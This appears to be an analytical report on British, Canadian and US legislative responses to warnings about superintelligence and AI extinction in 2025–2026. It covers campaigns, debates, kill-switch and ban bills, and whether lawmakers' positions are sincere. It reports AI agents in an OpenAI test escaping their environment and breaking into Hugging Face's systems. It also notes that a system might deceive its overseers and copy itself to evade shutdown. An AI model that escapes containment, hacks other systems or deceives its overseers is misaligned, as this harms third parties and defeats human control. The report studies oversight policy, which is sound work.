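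Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who is leading the campaign in the Lords, speaks of an existential threat. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported what success would mean to her. She listed serious investment in British AI first, then formal government recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Someone who knew only about the first aim might take her for an opponent of the campaign.

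On the page about its British work, ControlAI describes the signatories as supporting a campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI". ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, instead describes them in Andrea (2026) as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Miotti's wording is closer to what they signed.

### What the numbers count

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counted 140 briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, excluding follow-up meetings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs accounted for 42 per cent, peers for 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 per cent. The MPs' share is about 59 briefings across 650 offices, so most MPs' offices had not had one.

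On 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to lgonza and a co-author. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, roughly 7 per cent of the Commons. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and cannot vote on bills at Westminster.

About 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting with ControlAI, up from one in three in May 2025. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started, as well as those who never replied to ControlAI. Politicians who accept a briefing on the dangers of AI are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate measures how well the meetings go but is a poor guide to how other MPs would respond.

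The rate also implies that many signatures did not come from a meeting. lgonza and the co-author report more than 160 meetings. If each had involved one new politician, a rate of 48.5 per cent would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving some 47 to explain. The authors attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Some meetings may have included several parliamentarians, but García Martínez also describes existing supporters making introductions, and their number growing faster once it reached 40 or 50. Late signatories may have been following colleagues they trusted, in which case they could be sincere without having judged the evidence independently.

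Support may have grown more slowly after May. At the end of July, Ahmed still put it at more than 125 lawmakers, though ControlAI may not have updated its total.

### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient they found in recent British political history. They compared it with eight others, listed below with the number of MPs gained per month where the figures allow a calculation.

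| Campaign | What supporters did | Total | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the statement | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Big Ask, Friends of the Earth | Signed an early day motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
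| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against climate policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | – |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | – |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Pledged their votes | 223,737 voters | 12 months | – |

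ControlAI gained slightly more signatories per month than the People's Pledge, which counted only MPs. Counting MPs alone, it did no better than Zero Hour and much worse than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask, so the claim about speed depends on including peers and devolved members. ControlAI was at a disadvantage because it had about three people briefing British politicians on a subject few of them had considered, whereas Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI's results are good for a group of that size.

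The pledges are also too different for a ranking to mean much. Joining a caucus, signing an open letter and calling for binding regulation of a technology carry very different political risks, and the authors acknowledge that what counts as an endorsement varies. They chose the comparators and graded the difficulty of each request. They also belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, they let ControlAI comment on a draft, and they conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money. They disclose all this, but nobody without such ties seems to have repeated the comparison.

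The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, but ControlAI has not secured a law and had little access to the people who write government bills. lgonza and the co-author found 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison somewhat overstates industry's reach, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, but it shows that ministers were hearing most often from industry and its supporters before they answered the peers.

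### The debates of December 2025 and January 2026

On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons. MPs cannot vote there on the subject of a debate, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. Mohamed defined AI safety as the possibility that AI systems could directly harm or kill people. Another campaign group, PauseAI, helped him, and he thanked its staff in his speech, according to Westminster Brief. Because of this debate, it is hard to call the one planned for Ben Lake in November 2026 the first of its kind, unless debates on regulation and safety are counted separately.

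Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first of the two Lords debates on 8 January 2026. In the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2026), he thanks ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech and calls superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He wanted the government to publicly recognise it as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban. Fairfax told peers that he had first spoken about AI in the House in his twenties, after reading the book *The Silicon Idol*. He was worried decades before ControlAI could have briefed him, which is unusually good evidence of a long-standing interest.

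Of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister replied, only three used the word "extinction". Baroness Kidron was more concerned about Britain's dependence on American companies, and mentioned a £240 million defence contract for the software firm Palantir. Baroness Bennett began as a sceptic, then discussed power cuts in Berlin and flood forecasting in Northumberland. Baroness Foster discussed unregulated AI teddy bears as well as superintelligence. Baroness Cass shared Foster's worry about children and chatbots but was "even more worried" about superintelligence, and feared there might be less time to act than Fairfax's five years.

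Some of the speeches closely resemble ControlAI's briefing. García Martínez recommended memorable lines that parliamentarians could repeat to constituents, including that AI is "grown, not built" and that the head of Anthropic thinks people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. Foster told peers that modern AI systems are grown, Lord Goldsmith quoted the 3 per cent figure, and Clement-Jones used both three weeks later. Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Both lines circulate widely, so peers may have found them elsewhere. Peers also had briefings from the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the House of Lords Library. Even so, peers who used similar words should count as fewer independent opinions than the number of speakers.

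Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the recent warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems evading human control "was not regarding panic or science fiction scenarios" but about responsibility. He noted that some experts thought artificial general intelligence possible by 2030. He accepted that AI had to remain under human control, but he did not take up Fairfax's request to recognise an extinction threat. The government's view was that existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that let developers escape regulation. Leong said ministers were still working out the right level at which to regulate, and that he personally thought it would be "very difficult for us to have one AI regulation Bill to cover everything".

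On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hunt pointed out that governments had agreed arms treaties during the Cold War and that Demis Hassabis had said the week before that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. He also adopted Baroness Harding's argument that Britain could regulate a technology before it existed, because the Warnock committee of the 1980s had proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days.

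The ten speakers before the minister divided about evenly over a moratorium. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope". Foster and the Bishop of Hereford also wanted a moratorium, and Clement-Jones argued that rapid international agreement was possible. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, considered a moratorium unenforceable and supported Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones feared a "catastrophe for humanity" but saw no chance of agreement while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, thought a risk of around 10 per cent significant, but worried more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West restricted its own development. That was an argument against a unilateral moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed,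 but Markham also doubted that anyone could detect cheating on an international one.

Neville-Jones and Markham accepted much of the warning but rejected a ban, so a vote against one would be poor evidence that a politician is unconcerned.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium. She said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and was tracking capabilities that could help AI evade human control, and that a £15 million programme was funding research on preventing such evasion. She said the government was ready to take further action, but that she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation ahead of parliamentary announcements". She ended by talking about growth zones, data centres and the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit.

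Ministers gave similar answers to other questions. When Berger asked on 3 February when superintelligence might arrive, Leong said there was "considerable debate", but accepted that AI exceeding human capabilities would significantly affect the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In another Lords answer, the government treated even the possibility of superintelligence as disputed (Westminster Brief). An MP who asked about the whereabouts of the promised AI bill was told that "we are firing on all cylinders when it comes to UK AI" (Westminster Brief).

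By 16 July the government had a bill to offer, but it was a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In these answers, ministers neither accepted nor denied that AI could cause extinction. The consistency of the answers suggests that ministers were following an agreed government position, so the answers are weak evidence of what Leong or Lloyd privately thought.

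### The shutdown amendment

In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to write part of the warning into a government bill on cyber security. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let a minister order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" covered large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

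The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within seven days of ordering it. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for an emergency, and their operators could apply to the High Court for relief. Ministers would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

The amendment does not mention extinction, and its trigger covers both a criminal using an AI system that follows instructions and a system acting on its own. This breadth probably helped Sobel find co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and Mohamed. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the amendment as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. That overstates the text, which refers only to dangerous systems "including" those described as superintelligent.

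MPs debated the amendment, NC12, on 16 June 2026 in a large group that included proposals on food retailers and electoral registers, as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows. They then held three votes, on digital sovereignty, hostile foreign states and the sharing of information with foreign authorities. None was on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the bill passed its third reading without it. The co-sponsors therefore never had to choose between voting for the amendment and following their party's instructions.

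In July senior parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Sobel urged the Lords to revive his amendment in the autumn. It is unclear whether any peer had done so by early December.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel had a recent example by then, because in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 4 September the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking for an update on this and other matters (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Four days later Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

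ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would forbid systems that could seriously damage British security because they could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developing such a system would be a crime, with large fines or imprisonment as possible penalties. The bill would also restrict earlier work that might lead to such a system and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

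In his speech to the Commons, Sobel argued that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He gives extinction more prominence in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, where he cites the warnings of Nobel laureates and chief executives. Sobel may believe in both dangers and prefer to talk about the one that more of his colleagues recognise. A bill about national security also places the problem within the duties of a British minister.

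The bill had little chance of becoming law. The Commons normally reserves 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills. MPs whose names come up in a ballot get priority, and most other members' bills never get a proper debate. An opponent can talk until the time runs out, and few MPs stay in Westminster on a Friday to prevent this. The government can save a bill by giving it more time, but ministers refused to support this one. They were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

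MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often introduce such bills to draw attention to a subject. Sobel conceded that his bill might not produce an international agreement on its own but thought it would force the government to face the threat. Introducing a bill for this purpose fits the definition of position-taking, but it does not make him insincere, because a backbencher who wants a ban has few better ways to ask for one. The bill does not appear to have had a second reading, its first full debate, by early December 2026.

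### Canada

ControlAI moved faster to demanding a ban in Canada, where it employed one person. lgonza and the co-author report that this employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Politicians who sign the Canadian statement on ControlAI's website call superintelligence a national security priority and ask Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit it. They commit to more than those who sign the British statement, who ask only for regulation.

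The supporters named beside it include Judy Sgro, a Liberal MP, and two senators, Colin Deacon and Kim Pate. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which seeks independence for Quebec. His signature shows that the party was willing to take a public position, but not what each member thinks about superintelligence or whether they have thought about it.

Miotti writes that ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament on AI risk and superintelligence. He and a colleague testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI researchers Connor Leahy and David Krueger. All came to warn about the danger. A committee that heard only these witnesses would learn less about the opposing arguments than the peers learned from one another in January.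 Miotti does not describe the members' questions or mention any report or government reply.

At least some of this testimony seems to have been part of a broader study. *Evidence* (2026), a transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, shows that the committee was examining the challenges of AI and its regulation under a motion adopted on 17 September 2025. If lgonza and the co-author are right that ControlAI's Canadian briefings had been running for nine months, they had begun only about a month before the motion. ControlAI therefore probably did not cause the study, though it may well have influenced the choice of witnesses. On 26 January 2026 the committee heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, whose organisation, AI Governance and Safety Canada, campaigns separately from ControlAI.

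On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would place a duty to act responsibly on companies that run chatbots but would not prohibit superintelligence. Tessari L'Allié considered it a good first step but thought its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026).

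## Sudden alarm: the US Congress in 2026

Dozens of members of the US Congress called for action within a few days in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. In Britain, ControlAI won support gradually, through individual meetings.

A shock like this can change what members say without changing what they think. Some learn something from it. Others were already worried and find it easier to say so once their colleagues do. Many are just answering reporters, who have all begun to ask the same question, because declining to answer would seem like taking a position. Their statements can sound identical, so it helps to check what each member had said before September and was still doing in November.

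### April to July

On 16 April, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met executives and academics for a roundtable on AI and American power. Representative Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) mostly records concerns about more familiar harms. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to kill. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know how a congressional district could attract AI firms.

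Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted serious government funding for AI safety research. Mark Beall, who had described two races to the China committee in 2025, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Asking the question did not commit Crane to any position, but he asked it five months before the subject became fashionable.

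Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, spoke at the same roundtable about AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate. By the end of September she was one of the original sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence. She may have said more in April than the article recorded. If she didn't, her position changed considerably in five months, and the dates alone don't show whether she was responding to the evidence or the politics.

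On 29 April Sanders held a panel with American and Chinese scientists. Including Chinese scientists was an implicit reply to the usual objection to slowing down, which is that China would carry on. In May, 35 members signed a letter on frontier AI.

Democrats were already divided in June between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). One compromise, a draft by California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden state AI rules for three years.

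In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill. Other House members proposed bills that month to make security audits compulsory. All of this happened before Coxon wrote anything.

### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he had worked there for four months and gave up his equity by leaving. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, another employee, thought it could happen in the next few years.

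Hubinger and Marks could have contradicted Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs, but they agreed with it. Their agreement was a direct reply to the suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, though the two could hardly vouch for a whole industry. Coxon's departure is also some evidence that he was sincere, because he may have given up money by leaving. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that some investors thought it could be worth $2 trillion. Coxon may not have earned much of that in four months, but he had risked more on the claim than most of the politicians who repeated it.

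Little of this was new to Congress. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement and testified to the Senate in 2023. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". Bengio and Russell had told senators much the same under oath, but only five senators attended, so Silverman may be right about most politicians.

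By Wednesday members were proposing responses. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on testing. Josh Hawley told Sam Altman that his subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about it separately. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on the very broad topic of AI "and what the future of the U.S. looks like". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that Washington needed to wake up.

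As in 2023, many members of Congress turned to proposals and positions they already had. Lieu promoted his kill switch proposal, and Hawley used the subcommittee he chaired. Sanders announced that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would soon introduce a ban on superintelligence. But in 2023 senators had responded to a warning about extinction by asking about jobs and playlists, while most of the remedies proposed in September 2026 at least concerned the control of powerful AI.

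Moran sounded much as he had before, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. In June 2025 he had explained to the China committee how AI systems would soon do their own research, and he had sponsored the kill switch in July. His September statement was among the least dramatic, but his record is better evidence that he takes the problem seriously than a newcomer's talk of emergency is.

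By Friday, Solender had found dozens of members calling for action, most of them Democrats, though one senior Democrat told him anonymously that Coxon was wrong. Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be a top priority "in the next Congress" and told Republicans they should be ashamed. Greg Landsman of Ohio called the problem "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted regulation. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules that week, but companies that support regulation in general often disagree about its form, which Congress would have to choose.

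On the television programme *The View*, Ted Cruz called the subject "scary stuff" and pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks, which dealt with nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable. He and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that give to liberal causes and warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz could consistently find the threats in the bill frightening and think that Coxon was a partisan.

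Some Democrats had their own reasons to be wary of Coxon. An AI program built by a member of Hakeem Jeffries's staff produced a memo that month recommending hearings and oversight "rather than a bill". The memo also suggested that Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, avoid echoing Coxon because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and never used its material, so the memo is poor evidence about him. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relayed both the memo's advice and the office's statement from The Washington Sun.

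California did enact something on 9 September. Its governor signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

### "Hoax"

On Thursday 10 September, reporters at an airport in Texas asked President Trump about extinction from AI. He said he had no concerns about it, but was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win AI". By Monday he had gone further, writing on Truth Social that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and comparing it with the investigations and impeachments he had faced (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

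In the first statement, Trump described his own state of mind. In the second, he accused other people of lying, so a Republican who later said he was worried was also contradicting the president. Trump had earlier favoured kill switches, which makes little sense if AI poses no danger, though he may have been thinking of cyberattacks. His statements are consistent with sincere unconcern, but also with his being a little worried and thinking the race with China matters more.

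The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was milder, calling the industry's fears of extinction overstated and suggesting that the companies police themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told reporters on 15 September, but he said a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Yet if the leading American companies all slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as it would under a law.

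Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He was retiring and no longer needed the president's endorsement, so he was free to say so. Even he wanted the industry to write the first rules, after which Congress might put some of them into law. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

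Jeffries, by contrast, asked for immediate action in ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) and again the next day, and he endorsed the calls from leading figures in AI to slow things down. A minority leader cannot schedule a vote, so he risked little by demanding action. He would be able to create a select committee on AI if his party won the House, but he had not yet decided whether to do so.

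### The closed briefing and the last days before the recess

Sanders had invited members to a private briefing while the alarm was at its height, writing that Congress was "far behind where we should be". It took place on 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress. Members could ask basic questions off camera. Attendance is also stronger evidence of sincerity than a post on X, because it took up part of one of the last working days before an election and won no public praise. But it is still weak evidence, since a sceptic might have gone to hear Hinton.

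On the same day, John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. His version would leave the switch with the companies rather than the government. In 2023, Kennedy had asked the witnesses to imagine AI being used "to kill all of us". He now told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election. He was unsure whether even his own bill would draw an objection.

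Also on 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act at once, which Trahan announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The leaders did not change their plans. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) noted that most members were about to leave Washington until after the election, and that the party leaders disagreed about whether regulation was Congress's job at all. The AI-related bill that Johnson scheduled for that week dealt with data centres.

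On 24 September the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to Trump as he met President Xi Jinping, asking him to coordinate with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. The members presented this as compatible with American leadership in AI, much as Beall had the year before.

### What the proposals would do

Congress had enacted none of the main proposals by 4 December. Members had introduced most of them, and the Senate leaders' bill was still under negotiation when the talks stopped in September.

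| Proposal | Main effect | Systems or developers covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a new department has rules in place | Pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | Introduced, in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Requires a means of shutdown, which the government could order companies to use | Training cost above $100 million and annual revenue of at least $500 million | Introduced, in committee |
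| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Compulsory testing by the Department of Energy | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Introduced in 2025, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Public safety frameworks, with limits on state rules | Large frontier developers | Introduced, under revision |
| Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz bill | Testing of models with government experts | Not published by mid-September | Negotiated, talks stalled |

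Sanders introduced the ban in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar followed in the House a day later. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House text counts a system as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, or if it could act in ways that would destroy humanity or strip it of power. The second criterion turns the existential claim into a legal test that a court or official would have to apply to a particular system, perhaps before anyone had built it.

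The pause is a separate provision with a much wider reach. Its threshold, which the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year, is about a tenth of the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others a 10-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also want what they call a corporate death penalty for offending companies, and agreements to stop superintelligence abroad.

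A delay in staffing the department would lengthen the pause. A president who opposed the law could cause that delay by not appointing people, or could appoint a secretary who quickly wrote weak rules.

The kill-switch bill would require much less. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order them to slow or stop a system after consulting other officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

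Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it might not have applied to the break-in. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents had escaped from a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the agents were running on a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so the rules might also not cover a new model at first.

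Ordering a company to turn a system off might also fail if the system can deceive its overseers and copy itself elsewhere. The switch would help most with systems that are dangerous but still weak enough to contain. Fear of rogue hacking agents is reason enough to support it wholeheartedly, but someone who accepts the whole argument about superintelligence would want much more.

Hawley and Blumenthal used the September alarm to press for a vote on their 2025 bill. Their letter to congressional leaders relied on the hacking incidents, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do to computer networks. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". This was modest language for a bill whose testing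 programme would look for signs of loss of control. He may have been trying to make the bill acceptable to Republicans, whose president had called the threat a hoax the day before.

Of these measures, the ban most clearly commits its sponsors to the view that superintelligence is possible and could destroy humanity. But they risked little politically by introducing it, because a Republican Congress was never going to pass it that autumn.

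### Why the Senate talks stalled

The bill most likely to become law in 2026 was one that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was writing with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. It built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. The senators said the bill was aimed at catastrophic risks, particularly nuclear and biological threats, so it was closer to concerns about misuse than to Coxon's warning.

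*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far to go. On 15 September Thune still thought the bill was the right approach but wondered whether it would get "any traction". By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said he was frustrated.

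Agreeing on a text was harder than finding time for a vote, although the September calendar was short and senators often cite the calendar. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and had helped write the bill, so an agreed text would have had a better chance of floor time than almost any other. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Many Republicans wanted the industry closely involved in writing any standard, and House Republican leaders favoured broad limits on state regulation. The negotiators had not released their text by mid-September, so it is hard to tell which provision divided them.

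The approaching election also made compromise less attractive. Democrats expected to win at least one chamber and could hope for a stronger bill in January. Republicans would have had to support regulation weeks before an election and oppose a president who had just denounced the reasons for it. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party could pass a bill alone. Senators on both sides could have been sincerely alarmed and still preferred no bill to the other side's bill, so the failure of the talks is poor evidence that the alarm was feigned.

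### After the election

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The day after the election, Ansari wrote that the party's first task should be to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Casar reposted her message with the word "Yes!" (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*).

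The new majorities will not be enough for that. A bill supported by every Senate Democrat would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so it would need every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has since written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". His administration uses that term for AI in general, so he may not have been endorsing the machines that Sanders wants to ban, but he would be unlikely to sign the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan openings on some subjects but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

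#### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats could create a new committee without the president. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had discussed one with Jeffries the week before Coxon resigned, so Lieu, at least, was not reacting to the panic. Senator Gallego asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan committee to hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, privacy, elections and energy, along with ways to keep America in the lead. With that agenda, the committee could spend two years on AI and hardly discuss loss of control.

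Supporters argue that AI falls under several existing committees, each of which sees only part of it. The chairs of those committees would lose some of their jurisdiction, and Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming leaders were lobbying against the idea. Congress has also tried special bodies before. The 2023 forums produced a road map and a House task force produced a report in 2024, but neither led to a law on advanced AI.

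On 20 November, Democratic senators were still debating how to move quickly on AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). On 1 December they re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not said what he thinks of that idea. The House will settle its committees in the rules package it adopts in January, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* explains.

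The ordinary committee chairs may matter more. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Cantwell as the expected chair of Senate Commerce, where the Sanders bill now sits. As chair, she would decide which AI bills the committee considers. In September she demanded testing and safeguards, which is well short of a ban.

#### A caucus and a reworked bill

On 19 November George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran and Beyer. The caucus, an informal group of members with no power over legislation, plans to endorse bills, find experts for congressional offices and arrange briefings when an AI system causes an incident. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks, along with catastrophic misuse and threats to national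 security.

Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered notable because the White House opposes regulation. Moran is an eighth Republican. They joined more than two months after Coxon's post and after Trump had called the threat a hoax, so their membership is somewhat stronger evidence of sincerity than a statement made in the rush of September.

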